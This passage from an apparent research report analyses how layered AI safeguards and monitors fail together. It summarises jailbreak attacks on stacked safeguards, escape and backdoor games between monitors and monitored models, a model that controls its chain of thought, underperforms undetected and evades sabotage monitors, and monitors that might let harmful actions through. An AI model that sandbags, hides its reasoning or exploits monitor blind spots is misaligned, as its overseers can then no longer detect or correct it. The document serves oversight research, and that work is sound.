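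Neither measure predicts how much a new layer will catch in a particular stack, and neither does the layer's own accuracy. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when requests for human review counted as misses. The new rules caught none of the dangerous actions that any stack of three judges had let through, whereas a crude blocklist caught a few of them despite missing 85.7% of dangerous actions overall.

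### When a layer asks for human review

A layer in Yang's study could also send an action to a human for review, but the study included no human reviewer. Yang therefore counted misses in two ways. Under the primary definition, a request for review counts as a catch, as if the reviewer would always stop a dangerous action. Under the strict definition, it counts as a miss, as if the reviewer would always let the action through.

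GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than any other layer. Its miss rate was 1.4% under the primary definition, which counts these requests as catches, and 9.8% under the strict definition, which counts them as misses. The first rate was the lowest of the four judges, while the second was unremarkable. If a reviewer approved half of the actions sent for review, the miss rate would be about 5.6%. The choice of definition reversed five of Yang's conclusions, including how closely GPT-5.5's misses seemed to match those of the other judges.

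The main contrast remained under the strict definition, with pairs of judges worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers and the rules with one judge worth 1.86 to 2.09. A real reviewer would be another layer with its own pattern of misses. If the actions that confuse AI judges also confuse people, sending the hard cases to a person would help less than the primary definition implies.

### Difficulty as a shared cause

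Two judges may miss the same actions because those actions are hard to recognise as dangerous. Eckhardt and Lee explained coincident software errors in the same way. To estimate how much of the overlap this explains, Yang scored each action's difficulty as the share of layers other than the two judges that missed it, then compared the judges' joint misses among actions with the same score.

The answer depended heavily on which layers supplied the score and on how Yang counted requests for review.

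| Layers used to score difficulty | Share of excess joint misses due to difficulty, primary definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

Adding the rules lowers the share because their misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a judge. An action that a list of text patterns misses may be obvious to a model that reads it, so the rules add noise to the score.

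Yang concludes that the data cannot determine the true share, and that the unexplained part is not evidence of a shared flaw in the judges. It could instead arise because the difficulty score is coarse. Two judges supply the score, so it has only three levels: neither judge missed the action, one did, or both did. Actions at the same level may still vary in difficulty, just as the stressed periods in the earlier example could be mild or severe.

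The part explained by difficulty is also ambiguous, because the score measures difficulty only for this kind of judge. If all four judges had learned from similar text and therefore misread the same kind of command, the two judges supplying the score would miss it too, and the analysis would classify the action as hard instead of identifying a shared blind spot.

Hard cases can also make different kinds of layers less independent. Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code from another research team, and every layer missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the pairs of rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49 by the strict definition, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the main set. When Yang compared cases of similar difficulty, two of the three pairs showed no detectable association. For those two pairs, difficulty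 acted much like the shared stress in the engineers' model.

### Seven safeguards and an adaptive attacker

Yang cites one earlier measurement of this kind, on a stack of seven safeguards. It comes from the first version of Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which appeared in August under another title and with two more authors. The two versions count as one line of evidence, and the figures below come from the later version unless stated otherwise.

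Alotaibi and Ahmed protected two older open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, with the same seven safeguards. Two were filters that check the text of a request, and two were probes that read the model's internal states. The other three were a separate guard model that classifies requests and responses, an instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that takes a vote over altered copies of the request. The researchers then tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests, adapting the attack to each safeguard.

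This adaptation makes joint failure harder to define, because an attacker may use one wording against layer A and another against layer B. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities:

- **Shared vulnerability** is the extent to which the same harmful requests succeed against both layers, when the attacker can choose different inputs for each.
- **Shared misses** are failures of both layers on exactly the same input.
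- **The residual of the assembled stack** is how often an attack on all the layers together succeeds.

Suppose one wording of a request gets past layer A but not layer B, and another gets past B but not A. Both layers are vulnerable to the request, although neither wording gets past both. Whether a third wording would get past both depends on how the layers work together. The covariance formula describes shared misses because it compares the layers in the same situation x.

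### What two unprotected runs have in common

To measure shared vulnerability, Alotaibi and Ahmed first needed to know how much two runs of the attack would agree without any safeguard. They ran it three times against unprotected Vicuna and compared which requests succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.620. Weak safeguards could not have caused this agreement. Some requests were easier to get Vicuna to answer than others, and Vicuna's own tendency to refuse also affected every later measurement.

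The fifteen pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model had correlations from 0.488 to 0.646. These correlations do not by themselves show that the safeguards share flaws, because only five exceeded the 0.620 correlation between two unprotected runs, the largest by 0.026. The three estimates behind the 0.620 differed by as much as 0.094, so the study could not distinguish any of these pairs from two unprotected runs. Pairs with the guard model had correlations near zero because it blocked almost everything, leaving few failures to compare.

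The experiment gave no reason to blame a particular combination of safeguards, but the safeguards were still not independent. With a correlation of 0.6, multiplying their individual failure rates gives a badly wrong estimate of how often they fail together, whatever causes the correlation.

Alotaibi and Ahmed next controlled for how often each request had succeeded against unprotected Vicuna. The average correlation among the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the original correlation. With a statistical model of the same data, the share was 83%. On Llama-2, which refused harmful requests much more readily, the first method gave only 34%.

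The labels may have been unreliable, because an AI grader decided which answers were harmful and sometimes labelled the same answer differently. When one of the researchers relabelled many of the hardest cases, the baseline correlation fell from 0.620 to 0.594, and no pair had a higher correlation than the baseline.

The results for shared misses show that a high correlation can be misleading. On 800 attack inputs, two of the safeguards blocked nothing, so both were recorded as failing whenever Vicuna gave a harmful answer, and their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. An analyst who saw only that correlation might wrongly assume that both safeguards worked and look for a flaw they shared.

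### Attacking the assembled stack

Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on Vicuna. With the guard model removed, the strongest of the other six safeguards lowered that to 65%. Multiplying the six separate success rates would predict about 14% for all six together. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead counted the requests that had defeated each safeguard on its own, which accounts for shared vulnerability, and got 47%. When they attacked the six safeguards together, the rate was 57%.

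The count of 47% was too low even though it allowed for correlation, partly because it combined results from different inputs. The layers also affected one another. The full stack of seven refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some layers change the text or the model's instructions, so a later layer may operate under different conditions than when the researchers tested it. An analyst then cannot use the separately measured failure rates in the covariance formula, which assumes that every layer receives the same x.

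The first version of the study had the opposite result. The researchers predicted a 19% success rate against six layers, but their attack on the assembled stack never succeeded. They cautioned that this result came from one search and did not prove that no successful input existed. They later changed several parts of the experiment, including how they set the safeguards' thresholds and kept separate searches independent, so the increase from 0% to 57% has no single known cause. It still shows that a failed attack may reveal little about which attacks could succeed.

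### When the attacker changes

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Vicuna with a second family of attacks, which used about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first and was much weaker against most safeguards.

| Protection | Success rate of the main attack | Success rate of the second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Vote over altered copies | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Instruction that encourages refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 |
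| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The guard model was by far the best protection against the main attack, but it barely helped against the second. The second attack's smaller number of attempts cannot explain this, since fewer attempts should have made it less successful. The instruction that encourages refusal did not help against the main attack but helped a lot against the second.

An attacker who tried both methods would still find the guard model the hardest of these safeguards to defeat. In 300 paired trials, at least one method got past the guard model 64 times (21%), compared with 227 times (76%) for the instruction. A defender who tested only the main attack would not have found the 21% rate, because that attack got past the guard model only nine times. The second attack got past it 58 times, and both attacks succeeded in only three trials.

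The second attack also changed the measurements of dependence. The correlation between unprotected runs fell from 0.620 to 0.296, and the share due to difficulty fell from 71% to 48%. As with the first attack, no pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than the unprotected runs were.

### How far difficulty resembles a stress

For a fixed set of cases or a fixed attack, difficulty acts like a physical stress, affecting several layers at once without being aimed at any of them. If difficulty fully explained why layers fail together, their failures would be independent at any given level of difficulty. In both studies, controlling for difficulty removed only part of the dependence, though a finer measure of difficulty might remove more.

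But the difficulty of getting past a safeguard depends on who is trying and how, whereas a temperature of 2°C is the same whoever launches the rocket. The guard model was the same in both attacks but received different inputs, so its average failure rate changed, and the covariance between its failures and another layer's could change as well.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that "the dependability analogy stops here", because models of coincident failure assume a fixed distribution of demands while an opponent can choose new ones. That is too strong for the covariance formula, which works for any situation profile, but they are right to warn that measured values may not hold when the profile changes. If defenders knew that attempts would be split evenly between the two attacks, they could simply recalculate with the new proportions, and the guard model's expected failure rate would be about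 11%. If an attacker switches methods after failing, the model of coincident failure must include that decision. If defenders cannot say what other methods an attacker might use, the measured rates do not give an upper limit on the risk.

### Capability and goals remain untested

Neither study varied capability systematically. To test whether capability is a common cause, researchers would need to attack the same safeguards with increasingly capable systems, give each system the same number of attempts, and measure how often the safeguards fail together at each capability level. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B are about the same size and differ mainly in how readily they refuse, so comparing them cannot replace this experiment.

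Yang's judges included several model versions, but the effect of capability is hard to isolate. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 safe actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5, so Sonnet 5 may have missed more because it was less willing to block rather than less able to recognise danger. Yang had collected the two sets of verdicts under different conditions. The tested layer also sometimes changed during the experiment. In 50 of 112 batches, an older version of Opus answered instead of the one Yang had requested, and usually only the log of which model had replied showed this.

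Strong safeguards are also hard to study because they rarely fail. The seven layers around Llama-2 stopped all 300 attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1% for that attack. Because there were no failures, the result can't show which layers would fail together.

Neither study tested a model acting on its own goals. In Yang's study, the layers evaluated actions written in advance, and in the other, the researchers directed the attacks rather than the protected models. The results are therefore relevant to the part of a safety case about safeguards, but provide no evidence for the part about the model's propensities.

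## Capability also strengthens some defences

Most of the layers in Yang's study were AI models, so progress in AI could improve those layers as well as the agents they check. A developer can replace a monitor with a more capable one, have AI systems do safety research, and use them to find and repair flaws sooner. If capability weakens one layer and strengthens another, it violates the engineers' third assumption, that increasing a stress weakens every layer.

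### Stresses that strengthen

Some physical stresses also strengthen the material they act on. Bending a copper wire makes it harder to bend again at the same spot. The bending creates and tangles defects in the metal's crystal structure, and the tangles make it harder for planes of atoms to slide past one another. Metalworkers call this work hardening and use it to strengthen metals. But it also makes the metal more brittle, and repeated bending will eventually snap the wire.

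Pressure can similarly improve a seal. An O-ring sits in a groove, and the fluid it holds back pushes it towards the gap it must close. Within limits, higher pressure squeezes the rubber more tightly into place. Challenger's booster joints relied partly on this effect, but the cold weakened it by making the rubber slow to respond.

Physical stress and growth in AI capability can both strengthen safeguards, but they do so differently. Pressure tightens an O-ring automatically, whereas the monitor that checks an AI model improves only when a developer builds and deploys a better one. Protections inside a model, such as its training to refuse harmful requests, do change with each new model, though not always for the better.

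### Opposite effects in the formula

Suppose capability has two equally likely levels, and layer A's failure probability rises from 5% at the lower level to 45% at the higher. In one case, layer B's failure probability rises in the same way. In the other, B is a monitor that improves with capability, so its failure probability falls from 45% to 5%. In both cases, each layer fails 25% of the time on average, so if the layers failed independently, both would fail together 25% × 25% = 6.25% of the time.

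| Case | Both fail at lower capability | Both fail at higher capability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both get worse | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% | 10.25% |
| A gets worse, B gets better | 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25% | 0.45 × 0.05 = 2.25% | 2.25% |

The covariance term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04 in the first case and −0.04 in the second. Each layer's overall failure rate is the same in both cases, so an analyst who knew only those rates could not tell whether the joint risk was 10.25% or 2.25%.

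The pair with the improving monitor fails nine times as often as the other pair at lower capability, but a ninth as often at higher capability.

Testing at only two capability levels can also miss what happens between them. If A and B each fail with probability 0.25 at a middle level, both fail together 6.25% of the time. This is nearly three times as often as at either end, because A has already weakened and B has not yet improved enough to compensate. A developer who tested only the two ends would find a joint failure rate of 2.25% at each and might wrongly conclude that capability makes no difference.

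If each of three layers gets either better or worse as capability rises, at least two must change in the same direction. Suppose a third layer, C, gets worse along with A while B improves. All three then fail together 0.11% of the time at the lower capability level and 1.01% at the higher. The average, 0.56%, is well below the 1.56% expected if the layers failed independently, but the risk still grows ninefold between the two levels.

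### The gap between monitor and monitored

A monitor's miss rate depends on both the monitor's capability and that of the system it checks, but the example treats capability as one quantity. If both improve, the miss rate can rise or fall.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between a Guard, a model that tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, a model that tries to defeat it. They rated each model in each role with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

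P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini at that game. If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If the Guard is 400 points behind, it wins one game in eleven.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between models' answers. The slope of the resulting line is how many points of skill a model gains in a role for each point of general capability. They expect the line to be flat for models too weak to play a game and for models that already play it perfectly.

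Suppose the slope is 1 for a Guard and 0.5 for a Houdini, and the two start out equally skilled. If both gain 400 general points, the Guard gains 400 points of skill and the Houdini 200, so the Guard's chance of winning rises from 50% to 76%. If only the Houdini gains 400 general points, the Guard's chance falls to 24%. In this example, progress helps oversight only if the developer upgrades the monitor too.

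| Game | What happens | Effect of general capability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers (Guards) try to identify one hidden killer (Houdini) | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters (Houdinis) argue opposite sides before a judge (Guard) | Judges improve on most question sets, debaters stay about level | 51.7% |
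| Backdoor Code | A Houdini hides a flaw in a program and a Guard audits it | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | In a simulated story, an AI system (Houdini) tries to escape its company and a monitor (Guard) tries to stop it | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about level | 9.4% |

The last column shows the estimated rate at which oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points above the first trusted monitor, if the developer used the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer for the next step. Smaller steps are easier, but every one must succeed. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, all three will succeed only 73% of the time.

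Guards gained more from capability than Houdinis in three of the four games, which supports the idea that capability can strengthen a monitor. But one of those three, Wargames, had the lowest estimated rate of oversight success, so a monitor can improve faster than the system it checks and still start too far behind. The rate for Debate is also less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

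The Backdoor Code results are less worrying than their slopes suggest. Stronger Houdinis, the models that insert the backdoors, won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no better at escaping detection than those from weaker models. However, the backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people.

Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive, and in Wargames another model decided whether the escape succeeded. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The more durable result is that capability can favour the monitor in one task and the monitored system in another.

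A developer may also use an older, weaker monitor on purpose, because the inability argument may still hold for the older model but not for the newest one. Each new release then widens the capability gap between the monitor and the model it checks, unless the developer finds grounds to trust a newer monitor. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an attacker could exploit such a gap by conversing with a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitor does not understand.

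### Do more capable models have stronger safeguards?

AISI also compared models' scores on GPQA, a widely used capability benchmark, with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. The relation was weak, with an R² of 0.097, so differences in GPQA score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources developers put into them. Its expert testers needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards on requests related to biological misuse. Six months later, they needed more than seven hours with another leading system. The testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

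These data, on models released up to October 2025, are evidence against safeguards improving automatically as models do. They are weaker evidence about what capability makes possible, because the comparison did not control for how much effort developers put into safeguards. If one developer used a capable model to build an excellent filter and another with an equally capable model built none, the correlation between capability and robustness might stay low. Predicting how safeguards will change therefore requires considering the developer's effort as well as the model's capability.

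### Models that make the same mistakes

Even when every monitor improves, a second monitor may add less protection than before, because more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 models to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so the researchers corrected for this:

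similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes. If chance agreement is 50% and the models actually agree 70% of the time, their similarity is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

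Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models were more similar. The pattern held across the subject categories of both question sets. Harder questions were only slightly more likely to produce similar answers, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure of how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models had more similar errors even after the researchers controlled for company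 and, where they knew it, architecture.

The two studies are not fully independent, since both used answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Neither measured how often monitors miss the same dangerous action. Kim and colleagues' measure is especially hard to apply to monitors that return only "safe" or "dangerous", because two such monitors that both miss a dangerous action always give the same wrong answer. The overlapping misses of the AI judges in Yang's and Kohli's 2026 studies are more direct evidence, but neither study isolated the effect of capability.

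Monitors' errors can also become more similar while their joint failures become rarer. Suppose two weak monitors each miss 30% of dangerous actions independently, so 9% get past both. Two stronger monitors each miss 5%, but always the same 5%, so the second catches nothing that the first misses. The stronger pair is still safer, because only 5% of dangerous actions get past it. However, a developer who assumed independence would expect that figure to be 0.25%, a twentieth of the true rate.

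A separate problem arises when a monitor is similar to the system it checks. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without seeing the correct answers, and the judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

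If a developer uses one copy of a model to act and another to monitor it, the monitor may overlook mistakes that it would have made too. Training could also have given both copies a goal that the developer did not intend, and the monitor might then deliberately let harmful actions through. In that case, the propensity and safeguard legs would fail from one cause, however capable the monitor was. The experiments on similar errors are more direct evidence of the first danger than of the second, because they measured mistakes and not goals.

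Choosing a monitor less similar to the system it checks can help, but the most capable monitor available may also be the most similar. A weaker, more distinctive monitor misses more overall.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

A monitor's performance depends on the text available to it as well as its ability to interpret that text. Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, while they work on a task. Monitorability is the extent to which this reasoning reveals misbehaviour.

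OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text. Forkast, a trade publication, puts the measured ability to control the chain of thought at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

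One protection weakened in this release while others strengthened, as in the example with the negative covariance. OpenAI found Astra much harder to trick into harmful answers and better at staying within its authorised tasks. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol.

But flags may have dropped because Astra is less monitorable. Suppose both models misbehave in 2% of tasks, and the monitor catches 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's. The monitor would then flag 1.6% of Sol's tasks and 0.8% of Astra's. This concern matters to the extent that the monitor relies on the chain of thought. OpenAI also reports that Astra took fewer potentially destructive actions in simulated workplaces. This is stronger evidence of better behaviour if the graders looked only at what the model did.

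Capability may not be what made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same parts of a network several times, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning. Several experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

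If Astra's design made it harder to monitor, OpenAI could have built a comparably capable model that was easier to monitor, perhaps at a higher cost. Astra's better control over its chain of thought looks more like a result of capability, though training could also have produced it. Capability, design and training all changed in the same release, so their effects can't be separated from that release alone.

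*Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines the longer trend through 25 expert interviews and a literature review. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the report identifies more than twenty ways this could happen, and newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate. Current techniques still largely work on today's systems. The experts disagreed about whether designs that keep reasoning inside the network will replace written reasoning, so the report is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely it is.

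Different kinds of monitor may not deteriorate together. AISI instructed small models to underperform on purpose and tried to detect it. Classifiers that read the models' internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, so they could compensate for monitors that read only outputs and reasoning, which did worse as tasks got harder. They could compensate less on a larger model with a more complex task, where both methods became less accurate. AISI changed the model and the task together, so it is unclear which caused the decline.

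### AI systems that do safety research

Capable models may help make other models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures one at a time, including deception, compliance with harmful requests and claims that a source did not support. The models they had to improve were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

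Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write a description of it, and train the small model for about half an hour. A separate system then scored the result on three to five safety tests, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next. A method earned no credit unless it improved the score on every test, and the researchers disqualified methods that significantly reduced general ability.

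For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved performance on a test the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for follow-up also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while ideas from human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison with people is biased in the agents' favour. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison. However, the agents cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher, so a developer could run many more of them.

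Related experiments support the same conclusion. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built agents that outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, used an agent to reduce failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. Both projects came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, as did the work on the ten failures, so confirmation from other groups would strengthen the evidence.

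The experiments on the ten failures avoided two of the main difficulties of protecting people from advanced AI. Existing tests could measure each failure, so nobody had to judge work they did not understand. The agents were also far more capable than the models they repaired, whereas a developer trying to make its newest model safe has no stronger model to do the job. The results are therefore better evidence for automated repair of known, measurable flaws than for repair of flaws that nobody can yet test for.

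In the experiment, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the agents' code for cheating, so this monitor might have shared the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also used the operating system to stop the agents from accessing the hidden test data, a protection that did not depend on a model's judgement.

### Defences that arrive too late

An improved monitor offers no protection until the developer deploys it. At the higher capability level in the two-level example, B misses 45% of dangerous actions before an upgrade and 5% after it. Suppose the upgrade comes halfway through the time at that level. Both layers fail 20.25% of the time before the upgrade and 2.25% after it, or 11.25% on average. That average is five times the risk with a prompt upgrade.

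Repair is a similar race, between attackers finding flaws and the developer fixing them. Suppose attackers take 100 days on average to find a flaw in a layer, the developer takes 10 days to repair it, and attackers then start searching again. The layer is open to attack for 10 days in every 110, or about 9.1% of the time.

| What capability speeds up | Days to find a flaw | Days to repair it | Share of time the layer is open |
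|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Attack only | 50 | 10 | 16.7% |
| Repair only | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| Both equally | 50 | 5 | 9.1% |

If AI makes attackers and defenders both twice as fast, the defenders are no better off than before. AI may also speed up some parts of a fix more than others. A model that writes a fix in minutes saves little time if the developer then needs a week to test and install it. If a model's parameters are public, the developer cannot install a fix on copies that other people already hold.

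A developer can strengthen its defences before it uses or releases a new model. OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra training and evaluation workloads paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, and said it was investing in using its models to attack those defences continuously in simulation. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can also give everyone else more time to prepare. They can lengthen what AISI describes as an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious users can make practical use of it. The buffer eventually ends because the cost of building a model with the same capability falls.

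### When opposite effects need a new model

A parameter change is enough if the developer has measured how often each layer fails at the relevant capability levels and does not plan to change the layers. The covariance formula already allows capability to strengthen some layers and weaken others. The binomial failure rate model still needs a structural change, because its shocks can only add failures.

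To predict the effect of a new AI model, an analyst usually has to restructure the causal diagram so that it has separate variables for the system's capability and its monitor's capability. The diagram also needs to include the developer's decision to upgrade the monitor and the delay before the upgrade takes effect. If the monitor and the system come from the same base model, an arrow should run from that base model to the failures of both. Without these additions, the analyst might wrongly assume that the monitor improves automatically or that it never improves.

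The model fails if nobody can tell when the monitors are wrong. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it too. A judge that evaluates two monitors could make the same error. If both monitors miss the same 3% of dangerous actions, and the judge mistakes four-fifths of those actions for safe ones, the developer would record a joint miss rate of 0.6%. More data from the same judge would not correct it.

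People can avoid this problem by testing the monitors on actions they already know are dangerous, as Yang did. That works for actions like deleting a database or publishing a password. If a system's work becomes too complex for people to tell which actions are dangerous, and every available judge may share the monitors' blind spots, the developer has no sound basis for estimating how often each monitor misses a dangerous action or how often both miss the same one.

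## Risk models that include choice and an adversary

Even a developer that knows how often each monitor misses needs a risk model that accounts for its own decisions and for an agent that responds to the safeguards. Analysts can modify the engineers' shock model in four ways, each departing further from it than the last. They can make failure probabilities depend on capability, add the developer's decision, add an attacker who reacts to the defence, or calculate only an upper limit on the risk without predicting what the attacker will do.

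### Failure probabilities that depend on capability

The smallest change is to let a layer's failure probability vary with capability instead of treating it as fixed. A Bayesian network can represent this with a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity's probabilities depend on another. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an AI-enabled cyberattack, whose risk depends on the model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's vulnerability.

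*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a working network of this kind. An AI system's benchmark scores determine several risk indicators. These indicators determine the attacker's chance of succeeding at various steps of an attack, and also affect quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage from each success. The network outputs an expected annual loss, which the paper calculates for attackers with unrestricted access to the best AI of the time and for attackers with an AI that reaches the top of every indicator.

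The method can go no further than the second calculation, because the network gives the same result for a system at the top of every indicator as for a more capable one. The attackers' access is also unrestricted, so the loss figures show what capability adds to an attack but not how safeguards on the AI system fail.

An analyst of safeguards also has to specify how strongly the layers' failures depend on one another. *The Role of Risk Modeling* recommends using a copula, a function that describes this dependence separately from the individual failure probabilities. As with Littlewood's pumps, the analyst cannot tell which copula is right from the individual failure rates, and so needs data on joint failures at each capability level.

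### The developer's decision

An influence diagram adds decisions to a Bayesian network. For each option, the analyst works out the probability of each possible outcome and how much the decision-maker would value it.

In the earlier two-level example, two layers fail together 0.04% of the time below a certain capability level. Above it, each fails half the time, so they fail together 25% of the time. To use the more capable system and keep the risk at or below 0.04%, a developer would need twelve such layers, because 0.5¹¹ is 0.05% and 0.5¹² is 0.02%. Even twelve would be enough only if they all failed independently at a given capability level, which Yang's results for AI judges make doubtful. The diagram lets the developer compare adding layers with other options, such as holding the model back.

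The diagram gives a probability of joint failure for each option but no single overall figure. The developer doesn't need one, because it will make the choice. A regulator might need one, and can calculate it by treating the developer's decision as an uncertain event. If there is a 30% chance that the developer will go above the level with only two layers, and it will otherwise stay below, the probability of joint failure is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 0.04%, or about 7.5%. But the regulator should not keep the 30% fixed when evaluating a rule that requires a third layer, since the extra protection might make the developer more willing to go above the level.

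### An attacker who moves last

Neither repair accounts for an agent that chooses its situation according to where the layers are weak. Terrorism analysts faced the same omission in the formula that multiplies the probability of an attack (threat), its chance of success (vulnerability) and the harm it would do (consequence). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations among the three. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) came to a similar conclusion. An intelligent adversary exploits targets where vulnerability and consequence are high, so protecting a target also changes the probability of an attack on it. Risk is then some function of all three quantities, f(T, V, C), and not their product.

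According to the National Research Council, an analysis tends to overstate the value of a defence if it ignores attackers' ability to switch targets, and to understate it if it ignores deterrence.

Cox recommended two-level optimization instead. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least harm.

The ten-situation example shows how this can change a decision. Both layers miss 40% of attempts in the third situation, while only A is weak in the first and only B in the second. Suppose the third situation makes up 1% of ordinary use and each of the other nine makes up 11%. The developer can make only one of two repairs. One lowers A's miss rate in the first situation and B's in the second to 2% each. The other lowers B's miss rate in the third situation to 2%.

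| Repair | Both miss in ordinary use | Agent's best choice | Both miss when the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41% | Third | 16% |
| First and second situations | 0.20% | Third | 16% |
| Third situation | 0.26% | First or second | 1% |

An analyst who used the ordinary frequencies would repair the first and second situations, but this would not stop an agent that knows about the third. Two-level optimization favours repairing the third.

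### Defending, attacking and recovering

A defender can often act both before and after an attack. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) included both decisions in a model of bioterrorism. The paper responded to a dispute over the Department of Homeland Security's first bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in 2006. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) explained that a review committee had criticised the assessment for not treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

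A conventional event tree assigns a probability to each choice an attacker might make, much as it would to a pump that might fail. Parnell, Smith and Moxley replaced those probabilities with decisions. In their tree, the defender invests in protections, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds. Chance still determines such things as whether the defender detects the attack and how much harm it does. An analyst can solve a tree of this kind by working backwards:

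1. For each way an attack could turn out, find the defender's best response.
2. For each initial defence, find the attack that is best for the attacker, given that response.
3. Choose the initial defence that leaves the defender best off, given that attack.

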